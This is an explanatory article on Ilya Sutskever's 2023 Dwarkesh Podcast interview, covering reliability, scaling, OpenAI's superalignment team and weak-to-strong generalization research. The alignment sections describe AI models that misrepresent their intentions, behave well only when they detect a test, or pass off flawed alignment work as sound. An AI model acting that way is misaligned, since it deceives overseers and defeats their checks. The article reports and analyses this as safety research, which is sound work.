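# Ilya Sutskever's March 2023 Interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast

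## The interview and OpenAI in early 2023

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and was its chief scientist until 2024. On 27 March 2023 Dwarkesh Patel, then 22, published *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)* on the Dwarkesh Podcast, a 47-minute interview recorded at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Sutskever talked about how far people could rely on AI systems, how hard it would be to control systems smarter than their makers, and what people might do with themselves once such systems exist. Patel also asked about spies, Microsoft, and what Sutskever believed that his colleagues did not. About three months later OpenAI announced a research programme, co-led by Sutskever, on controlling AI systems smarter than people. In November he voted with other directors to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman.

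### Sutskever and Patel

Sutskever had by then spent more than a decade near the centre of deep learning, the branch of AI that trains large neural networks on data. In 2012, as a doctoral student of Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, he built AlexNet with Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky. AlexNet recognised objects in photographs far better than rival programs, and its success turned much of the field towards neural networks. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures so large for its time that Sutskever recalled to Patel that it was very difficult to use. He described the work as "a new understanding of very old things". Neural networks were decades old, and so was backpropagation, the procedure that works out how much each number inside a network contributed to an error and adjusts the numbers to reduce it. In his account, people had not realised how much a big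 network could do once trained this way.

He then joined Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, where he worked with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le on sequence-to-sequence learning, a method for turning one string of words into another, such as a sentence into its translation. He left at the end of 2015 to help found OpenAI. By 2023 he led its research and sat on its board, and Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023) introduced him as one of the architects of the GPT models. When Patel asked how the results compared with what he had expected in 2015, Sutskever could not recall any concrete forecast. He said he had wanted to make the biggest possible bet on deep learning and had made some aggressive predictions to others, but had perhaps "believed them only 50% on the inside".

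Patel was much less established. He had started his show in 2020, at 19, from a dorm room at the University of Texas at Austin, and still called it The Lunar Society when he met Sutskever. His first guest was Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, whom he had emailed out of the blue. Caplan's *My Dwarkesh Story* reprints part of a New York Times profile in which Caplan praises Patel for bringing "his own close-reading questions". In *Dwarkesh Podcast Progress Update*, Patel wrote that he had been "2 months away from quitting the podcast for 2 years", and that after moving to San Francisco he was building small demonstration products on GPT models with a start-up in mind. In Mercury's *The future belongs to those who prepare like Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), he said he had prepared to meet Sutskever by programming a transformer, the neural network design behind GPT models. When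 that article appeared, the video of the Sutskever interview had more than half a million views on YouTube.

### March 2023

ChatGPT was four months old when the episode came out. Microsoft had announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January. Guzman (2023) reported in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* that the company released its next model on 14 March. In its announcement, which Willison (2023) quoted the same day, OpenAI described GPT-4 as less capable than people in many real-world situations but at human level on various professional and academic tests. The company had spent six months working on the model's factual accuracy and refusals.

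On 29 March, two days after Patel published the interview, hundreds of people in AI and technology signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. They asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Mila announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) that Bengio, its founder and a pioneer of deep learning, had signed.

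Neither Patel nor Sutskever mentions GPT-4 in the interview. According to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), Sutskever did discuss the model at length with Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, in a conversation they recorded the day after its launch. Patel may have recorded his interview before the launch on 14 March, but it is just as possible that nobody brought the model up. The published transcript gives no recording date, but Sutskever talks about ChatGPT and the response to it, so they recorded the interview between the end of November 2022 and 27 March 2023.

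The gap matters for one exchange, in which Patel remarked that the models he had tried seemed bad at multi-step reasoning. He may have been judging the generation before GPT-4. Sutskever partly disagreed. He thought the models were bad at it when they had to answer at once, but "quite good" when they could think out loud by writing out the intermediate steps first. He expected better models and special training to improve this a lot. OpenAI later built its reasoning models, beginning with o1 in 2024, using that kind of training, and Sutskever had led the early research.

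### The terms of the conversation

Sutskever and Patel assumed listeners knew most of the technical vocabulary. A neural network is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion of them. Training sets the weights, and anyone who copies the file that holds them has a copy of the model.

A language model is a neural network for text. It takes in a passage and gives a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Next-token prediction is the main method of training it. The developers feed the network text that people have written, compare its probabilities with the token that really came next, and adjust all the weights slightly so that this token would have been more likely. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A model that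 gave it 50% pays about 0.69, and a model that gave it 1% pays about 4.6. Over a text of *N* tokens the average penalty, or loss, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to token *x* at position *t* after reading everything before it. Researchers had found that *L* falls in a regular way as they add data, computing power and weights, and they call these regularities scaling laws. Patel asked how seriously to take them. Sutskever's answer was that a scaling law describes only how well a model predicts the next word. He believed that a link runs from there to reasoning ability, but called it complicated, and thought that other methods might yield more reasoning for the same effort.

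The episode appears in one listing of the Dwarkesh Podcast as "Why next-token prediction could surpass human intelligence", after its most developed argument. Patel had raised the objection that a model that learns to imitate people can at best match them. Sutskever replied that predicting text really well requires some understanding of whatever produced it. People produced the text, and they have thoughts, feelings, ideas and habits, so he argued that a good enough predictor must have learned a good deal about how people work. Someone could then ask the model what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Even if no such person existed, the model could extrapolate from the ordinary people in its data.

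Sutskever had made the first half of this case to Huang as well, describing a network that learns to predict the next word as learning "a world model" (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). The second half is more speculative. Someone can understand how chess players think without being able to play better than all of them, and Sutskever offered no experiment to show that extrapolation lets a model outperform the best people in its data. He said extrapolation should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". He also thought AGI would quite likely need more than this exact approach, probably a combination of existing ideas.

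A network with only this training continues text but does not reliably answer questions or decline harmful requests. Much of ChatGPT's manner came from a further stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, and developers use those judgments to train a second model, the reward function, to score answers as people would. The main model then writes large numbers of new answers, the reward function scores them, and training adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Patel asked how long it would be before most of the data in reinforcement learning came from AI. Sutskever replied that most of it already did, since people were needed only to train the reward function and the rest ran automatically.

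RLHF is one technique for alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Aligning a more capable system is the difficult part, because people can hardly judge answers they do not understand.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Sutskever called the term ambiguous and said that an average college undergraduate would count as an AGI.

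### How the conversation runs

Patel divided the recording into eight chapters. The first six minutes cover misuse and the time left before AGI. Patel asked why foreign governments and scammers were not making more use of GPT. Sutskever guessed that they had not yet done so on a large scale, but said he would not be surprised if some misuse was already happening. He thought it could be tracked with special effort. The next five minutes cover next-token prediction and what might follow it.

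About eleven minutes in, they turned to data. Sutskever thought there was still plenty of text to train on but was sure that it would run out one day, and that developers would by then need ways to improve models without more of it. He also attributed OpenAI's retreat from robotics to a lack of data. He said that even a hundred robots were a giant operation and produced little data. A company that wanted to succeed would have to build thousands or even hundreds of thousands of them, put them to slightly useful work, train on the data they collected, and repeat.

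The chapter on alignment begins at 15:27 and lasts under five and a half minutes, including a discussion of OpenAI's revenue forecasts. The next six minutes begin with life after AGI. The longest chapter, at more than nine minutes, covers the daily work of research, Microsoft, Taiwan, the price of models and the theft of model weights. Sutskever corrected the premise of the question about research. He thought new ideas were a modest part of the job and most of the effort went into working out why a network had behaved as it did and which experiment to run next.

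Patel then asked whether it was odd that the data, the chips and the transformer had all appeared at the same time. Sutskever traced the data and the chips to a common cause. Smaller transistors made computers cheap enough for everyone to own one, people connected those computers, and the internet filled with data. The same transistors went into graphics chips for games, which turned out to suit neural networks. He concluded that individuals matter less than one might suppose. If he, Hinton and a few other pioneers had never been born, deep learning might have come a year later, or at most "a modest number of years" later. He admitted that this was a guess about a history nobody can rerun. Patel then asked one more question about alignment, and the last six minutes covered future breakthroughs and how much AI researchers should borrow from the brain.

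The interview covers many topics in 47 minutes, and many of the answers are only a sentence or two long. Sutskever was speaking as an executive, in his company's offices, and competitors could listen. When Patel asked where there was text that nobody had yet collected, Sutskever replied that "obviously" he could not answer for OpenAI. When asked how much better algorithms alone might improve models, he said, "There's only one way to find out." Such replies reveal little about what he thought. The few passages where he reasons at length, on prediction, robots or the history of computing, are better evidence of his views.

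Sutskever would not predict when AGI would arrive. "I hesitate to give you a number," he told Patel, because optimists who work on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take. Patel asked how hard alignment would be and how sure a company should be before it releases a model, but he never asked for the probability of a catastrophe, so the interview contains no estimate of it. Patel later judged that his AI interviews became far better after he wrote an essay on scaling. That essay was still his latest when Mercury profiled him in February 2024, which puts the Sutskever interview before it.

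OpenAI announced its superalignment programme in July 2023. Its board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Sutskever left the company in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024. Patel released a second interview with him on 25 November 2025, and *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025) appeared the same day. In May 2026 Sutskever testified in court in Elon Musk's case against Altman and OpenAI.

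## Reliability and the economic value of AI

Patel asked Sutskever what share of GDP would come from AI by 2030. Sutskever could imagine either a huge percentage or a really disappointing one, and would not choose between them. Patel then asked what would have gone wrong if the figure turned out to be disappointing. "It would be reliability," Sutskever said. People would still have to double-check all the answers, which would limit the value the systems could produce. He said both before and after naming reliability that he did not think this outcome was likely.

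Sutskever used self-driving cars as an analogy for how far off AGI was. A Tesla in 2023 looked as if it could do everything a driver does, but it clearly had a long way to go in reliability, and he thought language models might be in a similar position. Waymo had been driving members of the public around Phoenix without anyone at the wheel since 2020. Tesla did not start a robotaxi service until June 2025, more than two years after the interview, and it still had an employee in the passenger seat to supervise the car.

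Sutskever expected AI to be very valuable before it became AGI. He spoke of a "good multi-year window", running roughly from 2023 until AGI, in which its value would grow exponentially. He said that in hindsight the window might seem to have lasted only a year or two. This follows from exponential growth, because if the value doubles every year, the final year accounts for about half of all the value produced since the start, and the last two years for about three quarters.

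### What it costs to check an answer

Patel also asked whether bigger models would become too expensive to run. Sutskever answered that people happily pay a lawyer $400 for an hour of advice, so they would pay a neural network $400 for "really reliable legal advice", and the running cost would stop being an obstacle. His argument depends heavily on the advice being reliable.

Take a task that costs a person 60 minutes. A model drafts it almost at once, the person spends 15 minutes checking the draft, and one draft in five is so bad that the person has to do the whole task again. The average cost is

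$$15 + 0.2 \times 60 = 27 \text{ minutes,}$$

which saves more than half the time. Now suppose that the mistakes are hard to spot and the check takes 50 minutes. The average becomes 50 + 12 = 62 minutes, and the person would have done better without the model. The drafts are equally good in both cases. With a redo rate of *r* and a task of length *T*, the model saves time only if the check takes less than (1 − *r*)*T*, which here is 48 minutes.

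At $400 an hour, 27 minutes of a lawyer's time costs $180. A lawyer who can check the draft in 15 minutes could therefore pay up to $220 for it, and one who could trust it without checking could pay $400. If the check takes 50 minutes, the draft is not worth using even if it is free. Most clients cannot check legal advice, so its value to them depends on whether they can trust it. This calculation overstates the draft's value because it assumes that the check catches every mistake.

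Long tasks are harder still. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the result, it completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. A model that is 99% reliable per step completes 100 steps only 37% of the time, while one that is 99.9% reliable completes them 90% of the time. A small gain per step can thus turn a system that usually fails into one that usually works. Sutskever told Patel that reliability and controllability were the new properties he most wanted to see emerge in larger models.

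The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Real errors are often related, because a model that has misread its instructions will go wrong at many steps for the same reason. If a model makes an error at 1% of steps but corrects nine in ten of them, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

Sutskever also expected reliability to protect AI companies' prices. Patel asked what would stop the companies from undercutting one another until they charged no more for a model than the cost of the computing time to run it. Sutskever agreed that competition pushed prices down, but said companies would have to keep making their models better and more trustworthy, and that some might specialise.

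### Prediction, reasoning and data

Sutskever thought the existing method could go very far, and that a good enough predictor of human text might surpass the people who wrote it. A toy case shows part of this. Suppose everyone answers a kind of question correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are scattered over many wrong answers. A perfect predictor assigns the right answer a probability of 60% and each wrong one very little. If its developers have it always output the most probable answer, it is right every time, which makes it more accurate than the people whose text it was trained on. But this doesn't work when people share the same mistake, or when nobody knows the answer. Sutskever was claiming more than the toy case shows, because he had in mind an imaginary person "with far greater mental ability than the rest of us".

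In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, who holds Sutskever's old job of chief scientist, largely shares his view that most of the techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. The loss is the average penalty for next-token prediction, and *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) stresses that it measures prediction rather than success at tasks.

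*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, covers 13 models that OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means that the probability the models gave to the correct token, averaged geometrically over tokens, rose by about 2% a year at first and 17% a year after February 2026.

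The slow period is more interesting for Sutskever's forecasts. OpenAI's models improved greatly between 2023 and late 2025, yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from the shift to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

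This fits Sutskever's forecast that thinking out loud and dedicated training would improve reasoning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time reasoning models arrived. It could not separate the causes, because developers also increased reinforcement learning and the computing power spent on each answer within the same few months. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers have since hypothesized that models differ in how well they use a long output, so scores can rise while the loss hardly moves.

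In December 2026 Techkoll reported that an OpenAI model had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a famous problem that no person had managed to settle. The conjecture says that every space with the basic shape of a four-dimensional sphere is also equivalent to one in the finer sense that calculus requires. The result bears out Sutskever's conclusion that models can surpass people, but it does not establish that next-token prediction was enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that models learn to solve science problems and write code during reinforcement learning, and that pretraining loss does not measure this stage. A model that practises on problems with checkable answers can find methods that were never in its training text. Because the model's training combined prediction with reinforcement learning, nobody can say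 from these results how far prediction would have gone alone.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives some idea of how much the other methods contribute. It tracks how the capabilities of openly downloadable reasoning models changed over time when their underlying predictors were equally good. The reasoning models still improved 52% as fast as the best open models did overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is not sure that the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models.

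The faster fall in loss since February 2026 may also be the result of OpenAI catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the faster fall may not last. The sample of code was small too, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which might distort comparisons between older and newer models.

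Sutskever had warned that data would run out, and by his second interview with Patel, in November 2025, he was describing the years from 2020 to 2025 as an "age of scaling" that was ending. He said data were "very clearly finite" and did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. About three months later, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster. Pretraining had more room to improve than he suggested, but the lower loss may come from new text, text written by models or more efficient methods, so nobody can judge from the loss curve alone how close the limit is.

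Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate these causes on a small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models using combinations of model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. If large models behave the same way, a shortage of good data would slow progress a lot. Patel and Han doubt that they do, because a large model has the capacity to learn from poor text too. They did not test whether synthetic data can make up for a shortage.

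### How reliable the models are

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much work a model can do unaided. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long a task takes a human expert. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR estimated these horizons by running each model about eight times on each task and fitting a curve relating success to the logarithm of human time.

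*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the 50% horizon of leading models such as o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. The simple compounding formula leaves out this recovery from mistakes. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 12-hour estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks left that were too hard for the newest models.

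Time horizons shrink sharply when the required success rate rises. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's estimate that GPT-5's horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. By the rule for checking time, a 25-minute task with a 20% redo rate is worth handing over only if the check takes less than 20 minutes.

The two GPT-5 figures also allow a rough test of the compounding model. If fatal errors occurred at a constant rate per minute, a model that succeeds half the time on 137-minute tasks would succeed 80% of the time on 44-minute tasks. The measured figure for 80% success is only 25 minutes, so task length cannot fully explain the failures, and the model probably fails some fairly short tasks for other reasons. Extending METR's kind of curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about half a minute. This extrapolation deserves little trust, but it suggests that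 GPT-5 was far from doing work that nobody needs to check.

Statisticians and amateurs have both checked METR's time horizon method. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a large one. GPT-5's 80% time horizon falls within the 2 to 30 minute range. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times barely changed the doubling time, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

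All these tasks have results that a computer or a person can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update covering longer and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, OpenAI reported that week that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set.

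Wrong answers that sound confident take the most work to check, and OpenAI researchers have argued that ordinary testing encourages them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know", so a guess can never lower the score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses three points, so a guess with probability *p* of being right earns 4*p* − 3 on average, and guessing raises the expected score only when *p* is above 75%. The scheme would let people check fewer answers, provided the model can judge its own confidence, but it would not increase what the model knows.

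### Sutskever's diagnosis in 2025

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever describes the disappointment he had only imagined in 2023. He finds it very confusing that models do so well on hard tests while their economic impact seems "dramatically behind". He gives the example of a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model apologises and introduces a second bug, and when the programmer points that out, it apologises again and brings back the first.

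Sutskever suggested that reinforcement learning might make models too narrowly focused. He also thought that researchers who want good scores at a model's release tend to choose training tasks that resemble the tests. This would do little harm if models could apply what they learned to different tasks, but he thought they did so "dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and one who does very well after 100. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever said that models were like the first, only more so.

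A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever acknowledged that evolution may have prepared people for tasks that depend on sight and movement, but people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared them. He inferred that human learning relies on some better principle. He had opinions about what it was but would not discuss them, so outsiders cannot assess that part of his case. He also attributed some of the difficulty of alignment to unreliable generalization.

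The diagnosis changed what he would say about timing. In 2023 he had refused to estimate when AGI would arrive and had counted an average undergraduate as an AGI. In 2025 he said that humans are not AGIs, because they lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn as they go. He now wanted a system that could learn any job as well as a person can, and he expected it in 5 to 20 years. He thought current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", although the companies using them might still earn stupendous revenue. In 2023 he had tied economic value to reliability, but this later view suggests that unreliable models could still make a lot of money.

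Patel objected that if models are good at programming contests but poor at judging what a codebase needs, developers could train them on a wider range of tasks, including ones that call for judgment. Sutskever's account allows for this, because he blames both the choice of training tasks and poor generalization and has no experiment that separates them. The economic lag may also have other causes. Sutskever said that the world is big and that different parts of it move at different speeds, and checking a model's output can cancel out its gains even if the model generalizes well.

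Progress does not seem to have petered out since then. Pretraining sped up, and models began to solve famous problems in mathematics. Even their judgment has improved. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Newsroom America also mentions a heavily redacted METR study which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, which would be a large effect in at least one line of work.

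But better results do not show that models have become better at generalizing, since developers may just have trained them on more kinds of tasks. One of the four measures Epoch AI examined supports Sutskever on this point. On WeirdML, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, progress did not speed up when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI tentatively attributes this to recent reinforcement learning not having focused on that kind of setting.

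## Aligning models smarter than people, and life after AGI

Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that developers had "a pretty good set of ideas" for aligning the systems of the day, but he warned against underestimating the difficulty of aligning models smarter than people and "capable of misrepresenting their intentions". Such a model might behave well in a test only because it realised it was being tested. Recent models often suspect they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of alignment than it once was.

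### Several partial checks

Patel asked whether alignment would ever have a mathematical definition. Sutskever thought this unlikely and expected several definitions, each covering a different aspect. He said developers would test how a model behaves, deliberately attack it, and spend a lot of computing power looking for any gap between what they had tried to teach it and what it did. They would also use another neural network to examine its inner workings. He wanted to combine these methods because each one reduces the probability of misalignment.

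That probability falls less if the checks tend to fail together. Suppose a behaviour test, a deliberate attack and an inspection of the network each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three miss it in 0.2³, or 0.8%, of cases. But a model that can detect a test may well detect an attack too. If those two checks always fail together, all three miss it in 0.2², or 4%, of cases, which is five times as many. Inspection is valuable because it does not depend on the model's behaviour.

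Patel also asked how sure a company should be before it releases a model, and suggested 95% or 100%. Sutskever said only that the required confidence rises with capability. One way to make this precise is to hold the expected harm constant. If a failure of the new model would do a hundred times as much damage as a failure of the old one, the chance of failure has to fall from 5% to 0.05%, which means 99.95% confidence. Sutskever also wanted alignment to improve faster than capability. The two have no common scale, so a company would struggle to tell whether alignment was improving faster.

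Sutskever expected the method that eventually succeeds to use a small, well-understood network to study a large one that nobody understands. People would then have to understand only the small network, which could do far more checking than they could. But the small network must be capable enough to detect what the large one conceals, and more capable networks are generally harder to understand. He called the understanding of models in 2023 "quite rudimentary" and said there was no guarantee that existing methods would work on much more powerful ones. He also wanted to keep people in the process, and imagined human teachers doing 1% of the work of training the next model and AI doing 99%.

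Patel then asked Sutskever what criterion he would set for a billion-dollar alignment prize. Sutskever had been thinking about this but had not found one. He suggested waiting up to five years and then paying whoever produced what turned out to be the main result. This would avoid rewarding work that only looked impressive at the time, but it would not help a company decide today whether a model is safe to release.

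### Superalignment

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, announced a new team. They gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people, which they thought could arrive within the decade. They argued that RLHF would not be enough because people cannot reliably judge such a system.

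Their plan was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align stronger systems step by step. They first had to align the automated researcher. AI systems would help people evaluate work too hard to judge alone, and the team would study how training on judged tasks carries over to tasks that nobody can judge. The team would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network, and would train some models to be misaligned on purpose to see whether its methods caught them.

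Most of this follows Sutskever's answers to Patel, but the automated researcher is more ambitious. In the interview, he expected a descendant of ChatGPT to suggest fruitful ideas to scientists, but did not think this would let them solve problems they could not have solved before. About three months later, he was leading a programme that depended on AI doing much of the research.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed the commitment but was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan because he did not see how it made the hard parts of the problem easier. Leike argued that people only have to align the next generation of models, which is much easier than aligning a vastly superior system, and that those models can help align the generation after. This works if each generation can be trusted before it starts work on its successor. But a model good enough to make progress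 on alignment might also be good enough to pass off flawed work as sound, and later generations would then inherit the error.

Leike and Sutskever added in a footnote that solving the problem included convincing other researchers they had solved it. Like the prize, this leaves what counts as success to be decided later.

OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This meant 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the amount would not grow with the company. If OpenAI had ten times as much computing power by 2027, the promised amount would be only 2% of the total.

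The team lasted ten months. Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, Leike resigned the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share of the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely turned down its requests for more.

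One of them told Kahn that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% in each of the four years, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three and most of it in the last. Five sources said the shortage worsened after the board crisis of November 2023, when Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue for the team's share, stopped directing it. Another thought the shortage had existed from the start.

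OpenAI described the change differently, saying it had folded the researchers into its broader research arm, according to Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike with a post that emphasized rigorous testing of each new model. That summer, US senators asked about the 20% in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise to devote 20% to safety-related research over multiple years, NDTV reported. Altman then posted that the commitment was to safety efforts "across the entire company", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

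The wording of the pledge partly supports each side. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, so it never promised the whole 20% to one team. However, the stated purpose was superintelligence alignment, which is much narrower than safety work in general. The pledge also covers four years, until July 2027, so OpenAI could have given the team little computing power without yet breaking the literal promise. Outsiders could settle the matter only if they knew how much computing power the company had in July 2023 and what it has counted as safety work since.

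Many of the people who might have used it left OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, estimated that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

### A weak teacher and a strong student

In December 2023, while the team still existed, it published an experiment on a central difficulty of the plan, which is that people will have to supervise models smarter than themselves. No such models were available to study, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small model in place of the human supervisor. Sutskever and Leike were among the co-authors.

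The researchers first trained the small model on a task with correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, which gave a ceiling for what it could do. Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

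$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 72% and the ceiling is 75%, the PGR is (72 − 60)/(75 − 60) = 0.8. A student that copies its supervisor has a PGR of 0. A student with a high PGR can still be unreliable, since this one gets 28% of the answers wrong.

A student model can outperform its teacher because pretraining may have already given it the ability to do the task, so the teacher's labels only have to indicate which task it is. The simplest rule that fits the labels may be the correct one if the teacher's mistakes have no pattern the student can learn, but the student can also learn mistakes that do follow a pattern. Burns and colleagues found that students copied some of their teachers' errors, but that larger students copied fewer, even though training rewarded copying.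 When the gap between the two models was very large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student fitted the bad labels more closely.

The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. The results varied a great deal by task. On 22 sets of language questions, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% with supervisors closer to their own size. On the third task, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This task bears most directly on alignment,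 because the reward function in RLHF makes the same kind of prediction.

Burns and colleagues improved the results on each task with a different method. On the language questions, they added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when these contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, they improved results by using models of intermediate size, each teaching the next, an approach similar to the one in the superalignment plan. The same method brought only small gains on the language questions and none on ChatGPT preferences. For preferences, first training the student on the conversations without any ratings raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points.

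Two differences from the real problem probably make these results too optimistic. The large models had been trained on human text, which contains many human-level answers, but nobody has written down superhuman ones. A future model will also be very good at predicting people, so if people train it, it may learn to give the answer they would give instead of a better one it could give. To test the first concern, the researchers used AlexNet, which Sutskever helped build in 2012, to label pictures for a stronger vision model pretrained without labels. The stronger model still did much better than AlexNet.

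The experiment also differs from the situation Sutskever warned Patel about, in which a model misrepresents its intentions. It measures whether a student gives correct answers, and no student had an incentive to hide what it knew. It therefore tests whether weak supervision can draw out ability, but not whether it can expose that kind of deception.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's errors and concludes that the supervisor must itself generalize well and be well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Training must also stop before the student fits the supervisor's mistakes. People may well be poorly calibrated when they judge work beyond their understanding, so the calibration requirement is hard to meet.

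### What Sutskever changed in 2025

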